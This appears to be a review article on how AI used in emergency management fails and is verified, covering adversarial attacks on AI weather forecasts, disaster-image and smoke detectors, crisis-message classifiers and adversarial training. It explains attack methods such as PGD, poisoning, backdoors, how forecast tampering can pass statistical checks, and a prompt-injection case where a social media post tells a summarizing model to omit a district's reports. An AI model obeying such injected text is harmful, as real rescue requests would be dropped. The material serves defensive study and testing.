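# Robustness and verification of AI in emergency management

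## How AI is used in emergencies and what can make it fail

Emergency management is the organized effort to limit the harm from floods, wildfires, earthquakes, epidemics, industrial accidents and similar events. Practitioners usually divide it into phases. Preparedness is the work done before an event, such as assessing risk, forecasting, training crews and planning evacuations. Response covers the hours and days in which people need rescue, medical care and information. Recovery is the slower work of surveying damage and rebuilding. Many emergency agencies now use artificial intelligence (AI), mostly machine learning, which is software that derives its rules from past data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Pouresmaeil, Afroogh and Jiao (2025) reviewed 124 papers in *Mapping out AI Functions in Intelligent Disaster (Mis)Management and AI-Caused Disasters* and noted that most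 applications belong to the response phase.

### Four recurring uses

Hazard forecasting is the easiest use to check, because forecasts can be compared with the weather that follows. Weather services have long relied on numerical weather prediction, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere, whereas AI weather models learn patterns from past weather. AI models have outperformed the best numerical models at forecasting global weather, including tropical cyclone tracks, according to SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), an evidence review that European science academies prepared for the European Commission. Researchers have built similar systems to forecast floods, droughts and food shortages.

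A second use is assessing damage from satellite or drone photographs. After a disaster, software marks the buildings and roads that look damaged, far faster than a team of analysts could. But the photographs are only indirect evidence of what responders need to know. For example, a satellite picture shows how far a flood extends, but not how many people in the flooded area have no safe water.

The third area of use is emergency calls and public warnings. CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, describes call-center tools that suppress background noise, transcribe speech as the caller talks and alert staff to keywords. Other software translates calls or sorts them by urgency. The EU's AI Act classes sorting calls by urgency as a high-risk use. For public warnings, agencies use chatbots and machine translation to reach people in several languages. Firehouse's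 *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reports that one regional dispatch center is introducing AI in phases for non-emergency calls, with multilingual support.

The fourth use is in drones and robots, which look for victims, map fires, enter buildings that may collapse and carry medicine to places that can no longer be reached by road. AI can steer them, coordinate several in one search and pick out people or damage in their footage. SAPEA reports, however, that civil protection crews still mostly watch the raw pictures and video.

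In the United States, 42% of 911 centers are using, piloting or evaluating AI, according to a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals reported in *Survey* (Carey, 2026), an article for the trade site FireRescue1. The share using AI every day is presumably a good deal smaller, because the figure includes centers that have only begun to compare products. Respondents thought AI should start with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that it will never replace human workers. AI has not always been introduced in that order. Seattle's fire department used it to analyze medical 911 calls for more than two years, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026).

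SAPEA's European review of the research literature similarly concluded that AI does well at standardized tasks with a lot of data. Frequent disasters such as floods, wildfires and droughts produce tasks of this kind, including environmental monitoring, early warning, damage assessment from satellite images and the processing of social media. AI is not yet well suited to highly varied contexts, new situations without suitable training data, or decisions that involve moral trade-offs. Broadly, it is better suited to what the review calls emergencies, which recur often enough for professionals to prepare for them, than to what it calls crises, which threaten the basic functioning of a society under deep uncertainty.

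SAPEA's working group wrote the review in under six months and did not score individual tools, because performance depends on the hazard, the place, the data and the users. The review's finding is about kinds of task, so a buyer cannot infer from it how good any one product is. According to UCP Knowledge Network's *Responsible AI for Disaster Management*, the EU's chief scientific advisors welcomed the review and added that the availability of AI tools must not replace inclusive decision-making.

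### Accident, shift and attack

Any computer system can fail because of a programming error or a power cut. A machine learning system can also fail because of its data, and these failures have three causes.

One cause of failure is accidental disturbance. For example, a caller gives an address over wind and a siren, and the transcription tool writes down a different street. The error comes from a poor recording, and a better microphone would have prevented it.

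Distribution shift, in which the data a model receives in use differ from its training data, is harder to notice because the input may be clean. SAPEA gives the example of a flood-forecasting system that performs well in one river basin but may fail in another with different hydrology, sensor coverage or historical records. Shift can also occur within one location, as climate change alters a basin's patterns or the response to a crisis changes the data that come in next. Current models tend to be overconfident under these conditions, so a high confidence score is weak evidence that the input resembles the training data. One partial remedy is to combine AI forecasts with physics-based ones, which often extrapolate better to events unlike those of the past.

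The remaining cause is deliberate attack. Someone with a radio transmitter can imitate navigation satellite signals, making a drone miscalculate its position and fly to the wrong place. Military use has exposed drones' vulnerability to this attack, called GPS spoofing, and SAPEA's reviewers think it may matter in other crises too. In experiments, researchers have also manipulated AI weather forecasts by altering the observations that go into them.

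Accidents and attacks can look alike in the data, but they require different tests. An attacker searches for a model's weakest point, which random noise seldom hits. A model can therefore pass a thousand trials with random noise and still fail on one pattern computed to make it fail. There is little evidence about real harm. Pouresmaeil and colleagues knew of no widely publicized disaster that AI had caused, only smaller incidents.

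### The vocabulary of attacks

For deliberate attacks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a common terminology. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, its current edition, classify attacks by the stage at which they happen, by the attacker's goal and by what the attacker can do and knows. They leave out accidental flaws, and also ordinary cyberattacks on the computers that run the AI. (GPS spoofing sits awkwardly on that border: it corrupts the input, but it works just as well on a drone with no machine learning aboard.)

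An *evasion* attack tampers with the inputs of a finished model. The attacker makes an adversarial example, an input altered slightly and deliberately so that the model gets it wrong. If *f* is the model and *x* the original input, the attacker looks for a change *δ*, of size at most *ε*, that makes *f*(*x* + *δ*) wrong. The limit *ε*, called the perturbation budget, is an assumption about the attacker. For a photograph, it might allow each pixel's brightness to change by a few steps, too little for a person to notice. NIST cites well-known cases in which altered images made a vision system mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

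*Poisoning* happens earlier, during training. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or changes some of the training examples, for instance by labeling intact roofs as destroyed in a public collection of disaster photographs. A backdoor is a subtler version in which the attacker plants a particular pattern in the training data and later adds it to an input. The model misclassifies that input but otherwise behaves normally. In model poisoning, the attacker corrupts the model's parameters directly. Vassilev and colleagues consider this a particular concern in federated learning, where several organizations train a joint model by sending updates to a server.

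How much the attacker knows about the system makes a large difference. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including the model's weights (its internal numbers). In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Black-box attacks are more practical, and white-box attacks are useful mainly as a worst case for testing defenses. *Gray-box* attacks cover the range in between, where the attacker might know the architecture but not the weights. An emergency agency that adapts a publicly downloadable model is open to gray-box attacks because anyone can study the original.

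NIST lists three aims of attacks on AI systems: violating integrity (the model gives false outputs), breaking availability (legitimate users cannot get timely service) and compromising privacy (the attacker extracts restricted information). Availability deserves more attention in emergencies than it gets elsewhere. An energy-latency attack uses inputs that force a model into unusually long computation, and it needs only black-box access. A delay that would merely annoy an online shop's customer could mean that a dispatch center gets a transcript after the ambulance has left.

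Systems built on large language models can also be attacked through *prompt injection*, in which an attacker supplies text that the model treats as an instruction. The attacker can type it directly or hide it in material the model will process later, such as a social media post in a feed the software summarizes for responders.

### What protections and checks can establish

Robustness, security and verification are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. *Robustness* is how well a system keeps giving correct outputs when something disturbs its inputs, by accident or on purpose. (Writers on attacks, including NIST's, often use the word only for the ability to withstand attackers.) *Security* is protection against adversaries, and it covers secrecy and availability as well as correct outputs. *Verification* is finding out whether a system has a desired property.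 If a drone sends a foggy photograph unaltered over a secure radio link and the drone's damage model then misclassifies it, the system is secure but not robust, and people would need verification to find that out.

Suppose a river gauge radios the water level to an AI model that estimates a town's flood risk. Each of the main methods would do something different for this system.

In adversarial training, developers deliberately alter training inputs, keep the correct answers and train the model on the result. The flood model would learn to resist small manipulations of the gauge readings. This resistance covers attacks of roughly the kind and size used in training, and a larger or different alteration may still succeed.

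Encryption and digital signatures protect the message but do not change the model. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the data. A digital signature lets the receiver check that the data came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed them since. Neither ensures that the reading is correct, so a gauge jammed by debris can send a wrong water level with a valid signature.

Vassilev and colleagues contrast modern cryptography, which often rests on algorithms that mathematicians can prove secure under stated conditions, with widely used machine-learning algorithms, which have no comparable proofs. Theorists have begun to find limits on what common defenses for machine learning could ever achieve. Developers adopt many of these defenses because they appear to work, but a new attack may defeat them. Even when cryptography protects the data throughout training, someone who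 queries the finished model may be able to extract information about that data.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system, or a model of it, satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. For the flood model, the property might be that a higher water level never lowers the estimated risk, for all levels between zero and ten meters. Testing could not check every level in that range. But the guarantee applies only within the mathematical description. If an upstream dam fails and the description does not include it, the proof is still correct but does not account for the resulting flood.

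Empirical verification means measuring performance on test data, in trials or in operation. Unlike a proof, it examines the actual system in roughly realistic conditions, but it covers only a sample. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent tests, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence), so a system that handles 300 test calls without error could still fail on one call in every hundred. This bound holds only if future calls resemble the test calls, which they do not under distribution shift.

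### Time, missing data and adversaries

Emergencies impose three constraints on all of these methods, the most obvious of which is time pressure. It affects people as well as machines. SAPEA cites research in which crisis conditions changed how people process information and led them into biases, so human review is a weaker safeguard during a crisis than in routine work. The reviewers found no evidence yet on how much human control is adequate for different uses of AI in crises. It also matters when a method takes up time. Developers do adversarial training and most proofs beforehand, but checking a signature or asking a second person for an opinion adds delay during the emergency.

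A lack of data can also make AI fail. Disasters destroy sensors and cut communications, and the worst ones are rare, so there is little data for training or testing. Even information that exists may not arrive. *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Barr, Lesperance and colleagues, 2025), a US national laboratory's report for the Department of Homeland Security, found that poor data management hampers communication, resource allocation and real-time decisions. The report lists degraded data, missing types of data and provenance (a record of where data came from) among the problems that technology should address.

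The third constraint is adversaries. NENA's *Third Annual "Pulse of 9-1-1" Report Now Available* (2025) announced a survey in which US emergency-call professionals described a surge in system outages and new cyberattack threats. NENA, the professional association for 911 staff, ran the survey with Carbyne, which sells call-handling platforms and so has some interest in the results. An agency can also lose a system without being attacked. Tina Comes, who chaired the SAPEA working group, warned in the UCP Knowledge Network interview that Europe often depends on technology from elsewhere that could suddenly become unavailable.

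### Why the two kinds of error differ in cost

A hazard system can miss a real danger or raise a false alarm, and the two errors rarely do equal damage. Forecasters can weigh them by comparing the cost of acting on a warning, *C*, with the loss that acting would prevent, *L*. If the probability of the hazard is *p*, acting is worthwhile on average whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If an evacuation costs 1 million euros and would prevent 50 million in losses, the town should evacuate at any probability above 2%. This policy is right even though, at a probability just above 2%, about 49 in 50 evacuations will turn out to have been unnecessary.

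This is why overall accuracy is a poor measure. If 10 of 10,000 days bring a flood, a model that never warns is correct on 99.9% of days. A second model catches 9 of the 10 floods but raises a false alarm on 2% of the days without a flood, about 200 times, so it is correct on only 98% of days. At the costs above, the first model leads to 500 million euros in losses. The second leads to 259 million, of which 50 million is for the missed flood and 209 million for the evacuations.

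The sum leaves out that lives have no agreed price and that false alarms do more harm as they accumulate, since people who have evacuated for nothing several times may stay at home the next time. In dispatch, an unnecessary ambulance trip matters far more when another patient is waiting than on a quiet night. The rule also needs an accurate *p*. If an overconfident model reports 0.5% when the true probability is 5%, the town stays below its threshold and is not evacuated. An attacker can exploit either error, by suppressing one real warning or by causing so many false ones that people ignore the next. A robustness test that reports a single error rate does not distinguish missed warnings from false alarms.

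## Attack experiments on weather forecasts, disaster images and crisis messages

Researchers measure a model's vulnerability by attacking it themselves. They alter past input data within a set limit and record how much the output changes. Weather models suit these experiments because developers have published the weights of several leading ones and decades of weather data are available for testing.

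### How an attacker searches for a change

An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate how much, and in which direction, a slight change to each input value would move the output. Developers use the same kind of calculation, called a gradient, to adjust the weights and reduce the model's error during training, but the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. The attacker looks for a change *δ*, within the budget *ε*, that brings *f*(*x* + *δ*) as close as possible to a chosen target, such as a storm over London. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps toward the target and trims the total change back to within *ε* after each one.

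Many tiny changes to a model's inputs can add up to a large effect. Suppose a model added up a million inputs. Moving each by 0.001 in the same direction would shift the total by 1,000, but moving each by that amount in a random direction would typically shift it by about 1, because most of the changes would cancel out. Real models are far more complicated, but the same effect helps explain why random noise rarely exposes their weaknesses.

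The atmosphere is chaotic, so small differences today can grow into large ones within days, and even a perfect simulation would react strongly to some tiny changes. An attack on an AI forecast might exploit this real sensitivity or a quirk of the model that has no counterpart in the atmosphere. A physics-based model would share the sensitivity but probably not the quirk, which matters when one model is used to check the other.

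### False extremes in GenCast

Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, attacked GenCast, a Google model that was then the most accurate AI system for global weather. GenCast takes the two latest states of the atmosphere, 12 hours apart, and gradually refines random noise into the next state, which it then uses as an input for the following forecast. The randomness makes an attack harder because a change that works in one run may fail in the next. Calculating an exact gradient through every refinement step would also require too much computation, so the team's main technical contribution was an approximation that requires less.

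The researchers drew 100 sites at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban areas and gave each a random date in 2022. For each site, they tried to make GenCast forecast extreme wind, heat or rain by changing the data from two days (four forecast steps) earlier. They based the threshold for "extreme" on each year's largest departure from the seasonal norm, setting it at a level exceeded in only about one year in a hundred. This threshold is a worldwide average, so places with very variable weather reach it more often.

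The team limited the changes to represent an attacker who controls one satellite. About 100 weather satellites supply data to the European forecasting center ECMWF, so an average one accounts for roughly 1% of the error in the observations. To be cautious, the team capped the attack's increase in the total noise in the data at 0.25%. They measured this against the background error, the usual gap between a short-range forecast and the weather data that later replace it.

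| Forecast variable | Noise increase needed for a false extreme | False change at the 0.25% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | about 0.08% | 30.7 m/s (111 km/h) |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | 24.6 °C |
| Rain over 12 hours | under 0.05% | 221 mm |

All three false extremes could be produced far below the limit. At the limit, the false wind speed, averaged over 12 hours, was comparable to the peak winds of a Category 1 hurricane. Sites near the equator were somewhat easier to attack, possibly because the model's grid is coarser there.

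The changes are larger than the percentages suggest. Because the squares of independent errors add, a disturbance that raises total noise by 0.25% must be about 7% as large as the natural error (√(1.0025² − 1) ≈ 0.07). Forecasters would still regard that as well within the normal range. But nobody has measured whether one satellite could cause a disturbance of that size across the whole globe, and Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that they could not precisely determine a single satellite's contribution.

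They also tried two older attacks that other researchers had developed for image generators and robots. Neither produced extreme wind or rain within the limit, and only one produced extreme heat. A weather service that had tested GenCast with those attacks alone would have thought it much safer than it is. Any reassuring result could be wrong for the same reason, since a better attack might have succeeded.

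### Hiding real disasters

For an emergency agency, a forecast that misses a real disaster is usually worse than one that predicts a false one. Imgrund and colleagues tried to hide three historical events from GenCast's forecasts by altering the input data from two and a half days before each event's peak, when the unaltered forecast was right.

Cyclone Amphan brought heavy rain and flooding to Bangladesh, India and Sri Lanka in May 2020. In the altered forecast, the storm dropped its rain over the sea and weakened before landfall, and no rain fell over the target region. A forecaster who looked at the intermediate steps would have seen a plausible sequence of events.

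The attack on the 2006 European heat wave was cruder. The team targeted only the eastern part, but the extreme heat vanished from neighboring areas too. Forecast temperatures around the North Sea fell to between 5 and 10 °C, which should make any meteorologist suspicious during a summer heat wave. The team suggests that an attacker could avoid this by aiming for a particular temperature instead of the lowest possible one.

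One attack experiment on forecasts of Hurricane Katrina (2005) lowered the predicted wind at the true landfall site and raised it elsewhere. The forecast track moved away from New Orleans to the attacker's chosen location.

Three hand-picked cases show that concealment is possible but not how often it works. Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026) ran a much larger test in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*. They study weather control, meaning real interventions that might one day reduce dangerous rain, and reran the GenCast attack to compare it with their own method. They used all 219 cases of extreme rain in 2022 that passed the threshold, and changed only temperature and wind, one 12-hour step ahead. The attack cut the forecast rain in the target areas by 95% on average and brought every extreme grid point below the threshold.

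Their closer look suggests that the attack relies partly on quirks of GenCast. The attack made its largest changes high in the atmosphere, although this kind of heavy rain forms mainly at low and middle levels. In some cases the rain disappeared from the forecast and none of it reappeared nearby. When they fed the same altered data to GraphCast, another AI weather model, the forecast rain also decreased in cases from India and Brazil, but not enough in one from Japan. So an attacker who lacks the target model's exact weights might still succeed by preparing the attack on a different model, though not reliably.

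Ueyama and colleagues had some reason to stress the attack's flaws, since their own method is meant to be more natural. Their method is also a concern for defenders, because an attacker could presumably use it too. At one setting, it cut the forecast rain by 80% and still brought every extreme point below the threshold. Compared with the attack they criticized, it disturbed the rest of the world's forecast much less and transferred better to GraphCast.

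### Random noise, targeted changes and cyclone tracks

In *Forecasting Fails* (December 2025), Arif, Chen and colleagues attacked FourCastNet, an older AI weather model. FourCastNet's developers had shown that adding random noise to the starting conditions hardly changed its average forecast. Arif and colleagues computed changes to those conditions meant to pull the 24-hour forecast toward the weather five days ahead. In one version they altered only surface temperature, and in another only surface temperature over part of South America. They report that these changes were 0.565 and 0.105 times the size of the random noise, yet distorted the forecast substantially.

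This comparison is less striking than it looks because it adds up the disturbance over the entire input. The random noise altered all 20 variables everywhere, whereas the targeted changes altered only one variable, and in one case only within a small region. Per altered value, the targeted changes were about 2.5 times as large as the noise in the first version and about twice as large in the second. The experiment therefore shows that a concentrated, targeted change can do more damage than a larger total amount of scattered noise, but not that the model is vulnerable to changes too small to notice at any one place. The regional attack also fell short of its target, perhaps because the model mixes information from neighboring areas, which dilutes a local change. The experiment, like the GenCast attack, was white-box.

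Emergency managers mostly act on products made from forecasts of pressure and wind, such as a cyclone's predicted track, rather than on the forecasts themselves. In *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025) therefore attacked the whole chain, in which GraphCast forecasts the weather and a separate program, TempestExtremes, finds the cyclones in the forecast. They assumed full knowledge of GraphCast but treated TempestExtremes as a black box and trained a substitute model to imitate it. By altering only GraphCast's inputs, they produced about 65% of their target tracks in tests on ten major cyclones, compared with 4% for the best earlier method.

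Removing a storm from the forecast was easier than moving it. For Hurricane Zeta (2020), the attack removed the forecast track completely. It failed to create a false track an average of 755 km away, and when the target track was 480 km away, the forecast matched it only at the start. Deng and colleagues count targets 240 km and 180 km away as successes, but their scoring accepts any position within two degrees (about 220 km) of the target, so a storm that had barely moved could have passed.

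Deng and colleagues also allowed much larger changes than the GenCast team did, up to three standard deviations for any value, and some of the results were physically implausible. Forecasters track the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly half its value at sea level. In the records of 285 cyclones, that height never exceeded about 6,030 meters, but the attack pushed it to about 6,460. Deng and colleagues call the excess slight and think a tighter limit would remove it. A simple check against historical extremes would catch the attack in its current form.

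### Can statistics reveal the tampering?

Weather services reject readings that look impossible or disagree with neighboring readings, but they designed these checks to catch faulty instruments. Imgrund and colleagues tried to detect their attack with a better test, the chi-square test, which compares the total variance of the data with the variance that natural error should produce. The test detected false wind extremes 3.07% of the time, false heat 2.96% and false rain 0.20%. It almost always caught one of the two older attacks, and it caught the other about 95% of the time for wind and rain and 46% for heat.

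The setup favors the defender because it assumes that natural error has a constant variance, which the weather service knows exactly. Real errors vary and nobody knows their size precisely, so in practice the same test would miss more attacks or raise more false alarms. On the other hand, the detection rates are for attacks that just reach the extreme threshold. The enormous false values at the 0.25% limit need more noise and would be easier to detect. The test also measures only the amount of noise, not its pattern.

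Deng and colleagues tested a detector that learns the usual spatial structure of clean weather data and scores how badly a new input fits. With the alarm set for a false-alarm rate of about 5%, it caught 30% of their attacks. They then trained it on which variables the attack tends to disturb, using examples from nine cyclones and testing on the tenth, and it caught 80%. With the alarm set for a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught none, with or without the extra training.

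That makes detection look more promising than the chi-square result suggests, but the detector had already encountered the same attack method, and a real attacker could adapt. At the 5% setting, a center that runs a forecast every six hours would also get a false alarm about every five days. Deng and colleagues observed none in their test, but ten cyclones are too few to show that the true rate is lower.

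### What a real attacker would need

These experiments give the attacker several advantages. The most realistic is access to the model's weights, because the weights of many leading weather models are public. Without them, the attacker would have to learn from the model's outputs. Imgrund and colleagues point out that a system producing one forecast every 12 hours would take about 500 days to answer 1,000 queries. Keeping the weights secret would therefore help, although someone could slowly train an imitation of the model on its published forecasts.

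The assumption about where the attack happens is more doubtful. The GenCast experiment altered the finished global grid, which weather services produce by merging readings from satellites, balloons, ships, aircraft and ground stations. This process, called data assimilation, weighs each reading against the others and against a recent forecast. A real attacker could alter only some of the raw readings, and would have to predict what assimilation would do to them and have a good estimate of the grid before the service had finished producing it. Imgrund and colleagues reply that their noise limit is conservative and that newer AI systems will take in raw observations directly, which would let an attacker compute the right changes to them. That is a reasonable expectation about future systems, but the study shows a weakness in the model more than a working attack on a weather service.

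Computing time is unlikely to stop an attacker. Ueyama and colleagues ran their version of the GenCast attack in about 14 seconds per event, and the cyclone attack took about nine minutes on a single graphics processor.

To prevent an evacuation, the attacker would also have to corrupt successive forecasts until it was too late to leave, because forecasts are updated at least twice a day and an uncorrupted update would reveal the hidden storm. Each additional attack would be another chance of being caught. However, assimilation carries information forward from earlier forecasts, so the effects of repeated small changes might accumulate. Imgrund and colleagues leave this question open, but it is important because emergency agencies make decisions over a series of forecasts.

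### Checking against a physics-based forecast

Forecasters could use a fast AI model for routine work and run numerical weather prediction as a check whenever it forecasts something extreme, but this would protect only against false alarms. Imgrund and colleagues explain that if an attacker has hidden a storm, the AI model forecasts ordinary weather and nothing triggers the check.

Running both models every time would close that gap, though it would give up much of the savings in computing. Imgrund and colleagues object that a disagreement would not prove an attack, since AI models sometimes predict real extremes earlier and more accurately than physics-based ones. But an agency does not need proof of an attack to act. A town that evacuates at a 2% chance of landfall should act on the physics-based model's forecast of one unless it is almost certain that this model is wrong.

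It is unclear whether the two models would disagree, because both start from the same observations. Ueyama and colleagues note that changes that are not in physical balance may die out quickly in a physics-based simulation, which would make the hidden storm reappear there. They did not test this, and doing so would be one of the most useful next experiments.

Imgrund and colleagues consider two other defenses. Adversarial training would probably take too much computation for models of this size, or make their forecasts worse. Using only trusted data sources would reduce the risk but also make forecasts less accurate, and digital signatures on sensor data would not help if a satellite's operator were the attacker. They conclude that weather services should delay large-scale use of AI models unless they can fully trust their data. This recommendation seems too strong for services that keep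 running a physics-based forecast alongside the AI model, but it is fair for any that plan to switch off their physics-based forecast.

### Wildfire smoke and aerial photographs

Wildfire detection software searches images from networks of hilltop cameras for the first smoke. In *Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning-based Wildfire Prediction Models*, Ide and Yang (2024) tested two such detectors. YOLOv8 is a convolutional network, which analyzes an image by combining information from small neighboring patches. RT-DETR is a transformer, which relates all parts of the image to one another. Ide and Yang trained both on about 2,700 images and tested them on 1,661 others, all of which contained smoke.

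Ide and Yang added random noise to whole images and pasted small pictures of clouds into them. This method works on any model and resembles problems that real cameras have, such as poor transmission from remote sites. Despite the paper's title, the method did not search for the detectors' weak points, so the results cannot show how the detectors would hold up against a computed attack.

At one moderate noise level, the transformer lost 87% of its average precision and the convolutional network lost 51%. Average precision is a standard score that combines finding the smoke and locating it correctly. A person would barely have noticed the noise, but the procedure also darkens the image as it adds noise, so dimming may account for part of the loss. In the examples Ide and Yang show, the two detectors also failed in different ways, which a fire service would need to know about. The convolutional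 network missed faint smoke, while the transformer began to mistake clear sky for smoke.

The cloud test is harder to interpret. Ide and Yang placed a small cloud at each of 625 positions in every image and counted how often the classification changed between "smoke" and "no smoke." They report average flip rates of about 50% for the convolutional network and 34% for the transformer, and describe these as detections lost because of a cloud. But their formulas measure the reverse, how often adding a cloud made the detector find smoke it had missed. The numbers do not quite fit that reading either, because the convolutional network originally missed only 165 of the 1,661 images, too few to produce an average of 50% across the whole set. Until this is resolved, the result should not be used as evidence that clouds make detectors miss smoke.

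Out of more than a million placements, the convolutional network marked the pasted cloud itself as smoke 32 times and the transformer 98 times. These counts are too low to support the general struggle to tell clouds from smoke that Ide and Yang describe in their summary. Every test image contained real smoke, so the experiment also doesn't show how often either detector would raise an alarm on a cloudy day without a fire.

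Computed attacks on disaster images are far more damaging. In *Adversarial Training for Aerial Disaster Recognition* (2025), a model sorted aerial photographs into floods, fires, earthquakes and normal scenes with 93.25% accuracy. A PGD attack cut this to as low as 21%, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

### Crisis messages

Attacks on text work differently, because an attacker cannot change a word by a quarter of a percent. The attacker can misspell it, replace it with a synonym or rearrange the sentence, and the natural limit is that a human reader should still understand the same thing. If a classifier has learned to mark messages containing "trapped" as urgent, someone could try "can't get out" or "traped" and see whether the message drops down the queue. People in distress also write like this, often in a second language, so the weakness can do harm even without an attacker.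 The percentages for weather and images do not apply to text, because the inputs and the limits on the attacker are so different.

Attackers seldom have much reason to disguise a genuine plea for help, however, and few would be in a position to alter one. Inventing messages is easier. Suppose 100 real requests for rescue arrive in an hour and someone posts 400 false ones. Even a classifier that makes no mistakes will pass on all 500, because each describes a person who needs rescue, and crews responding to the 400 false ones will find nobody to rescue. Making the classifier more robust to odd wording would not help. The agency has to check the claims against something else, such as the phone's location, a call back or a second report from the same street.

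Language models that summarize incoming messages are vulnerable to both problems and to prompt injection, for instance when a post contains an instruction to leave out reports from a certain district. A useful experiment would mix such posts into a realistic stream of messages and separately count the genuine requests missing from the summary and the false ones included in it. It should also record how long staff take to notice the errors, since a summary saves time only if nobody has to read all the original messages.

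### Has it happened in a real emergency?

None of these studies cites a case in which someone fooled an AI model during a real emergency, though they mention other kinds of incidents. Arif and colleagues recount that in 2014 hackers broke into systems of the US weather agency NOAA, compromised four websites and temporarily interrupted satellite images. The attack made data unavailable rather than subtly changing a forecast.

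In April 2026, a temperature sensor at Paris's Charles de Gaulle airport twice recorded unexpected jumps, and users of the betting site Polymarket made money from them, according to a CNN report by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. The French weather service filed a complaint about tampering. NPR (2026) reported that local meteorologists had ruled out a natural cause, and that people on online forums suspected a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer. French authorities were still investigating in late April.

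The case involved no AI model or emergency, and the tampering, if it was tampering, was clumsy. The jump stood out as soon as people compared the sensor with another one in Paris, the kind of check that the GenCast attack is designed to pass. But the case suggests that someone may corrupt official weather data for ordinary financial gain, and that tampering with a sensor can be much easier than taking over a satellite.

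## Adversarial training and how well it protects disaster-image models

Adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately altered inputs, is the most widely studied defense for image models. Developers must keep attacking the model during training because every update to its weights changes which alterations fool it. In *Adversarial Training for Aerial Disaster Recognition*, Kose and Zhou tried this defense on the aerial photographs that an ordinary model could barely recognize after their PGD attack.

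### How it works and what it costs

Ordinary training makes the model's average error small, and adversarial training tries to keep it small even after an attacker has altered each input as harmfully as the budget allows. Most researchers use the form that Madry and colleagues proposed in 2017:

min over *θ* of the average, over all (*x*, *y*) in *D*, of [ max over |*δ*| ≤ *ε* of *J*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

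*D* is the training set, *x* is a photograph in it, *y* is the correct label and *θ* are the model's weights. The loss *J* grows as the model's answer gets worse. *δ* is the change to the photograph, and |*δ*| ≤ *ε* means no pixel may change by more than *ε*. This is called a min-max objective because the attacker maximizes the loss inside the brackets and the developer minimizes the result.

For a large network, finding the true maximum is impractical. Developers approximate it with PGD, which repeats this update:

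*x*ₜ₊₁ = Proj( *x*ₜ + *α* · sign(∇ₓ*J*(*θ*, *x*ₜ, *y*)) )

Here *x*ₜ is the photograph after *t* steps. The gradient ∇ₓ*J* measures how fast the loss would rise if each pixel became brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction (+1 or −1), so each pixel moves by the same step size *α*. Proj limits each pixel's total change from its original value to *ε*. If *ε* is 0.031, *α* is 0.010 and a pixel starts at a brightness of 0.500, three steps upward bring it to 0.530. A fourth would bring it to 0.540, but the projection reduces that to 0.531.

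PGD finds a harmful change to an image, though not necessarily the most harmful one. If the search during training is too weak, the model may learn to resist the changes that search finds and few others.

Each attack step requires a gradient, which takes about as much computing as one ordinary training pass. With 10 attack steps, an altered image requires 11 passes (10 for the attack and one for training), and an unaltered image requires one. If developers alter half the images, the average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 11 = 6 passes per image, so training takes about six times the usual computing. With 30 steps, it takes about 16 times as much.

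An adversarially trained model runs as fast as an ordinary one because all the extra computation happens during training. This is the method's main attraction for an emergency service. Kose and Zhou caution that the number of PGD steps affects how quickly a drone can classify images, but that would be true only if the drone ran the attack itself.

### The disaster-image experiment

Kose and Zhou started with ResNet-50, a common convolutional network already trained to recognize everyday objects. They selected 4,000 images, 1,000 for each of the four classes, from AIDERV2, a collection of 167,723 satellite and drone photographs. They used 3,200 to train the network further, 400 to check progress and 400 for the final test.

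They attacked the model with 45 versions of PGD, combining three budgets (4/255, 8/255 and 16/255), five step sizes from 0.001 to 0.020, and 10, 20 or 30 steps. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 in increments of 1/255, so a budget of 4/255 allows a change of up to four levels. In their sample images, changes of that size were nearly invisible, and even those made with the largest budget looked natural at a glance.

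The researchers then reused the same settings to train new models on an equal mix of clean and altered images. Accuracy on clean photographs fell from 93.25% to 91%. Accuracy under attack was 21% to 31.25% for the undefended model and 75% to 87.2% for the models with adversarial training. Gaining more than 50 points under attack while losing about two on clean photographs would be a very good trade-off.

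### How to read the results

The table below shows the results for the smallest step size. The three percentages in each cell are for budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, in that order.

| Steps of 0.001 | Farthest a pixel can move | Undefended model | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 31.00, 31.00, 31.00 | 87.2, 86.5, 85.1 |
| 20 | 0.020 | 29.50, 29.25, 29.25 | 86.0, 85.3, 83.4 |
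| 30 | 0.030 | 28.75, 27.50, 27.50 | 85.0, 84.1, 81.5 |

Ten steps of 0.001 can move a pixel by at most 0.010, so the attack never reaches even the smallest of the three budgets, 4/255 (about 0.0157). The three attacks in the first row are therefore identical, which explains why the undefended model scored exactly 31% each time. For the same reason, the two larger budgets give identical results in the second and third rows, so the experiment has fewer than 45 different attacks.

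The last column is harder to explain. If one trained model faced all three attacks in the first row, its scores should also have been identical. If each setting had its own model, the three models also had the same training, because the budget had no effect there either, and their scores differ by chance. But chance would not produce such an orderly pattern across all 45 settings, where the trained models' accuracy falls with every increase in budget, step size or number of steps. The undefended model's results are much less regular.

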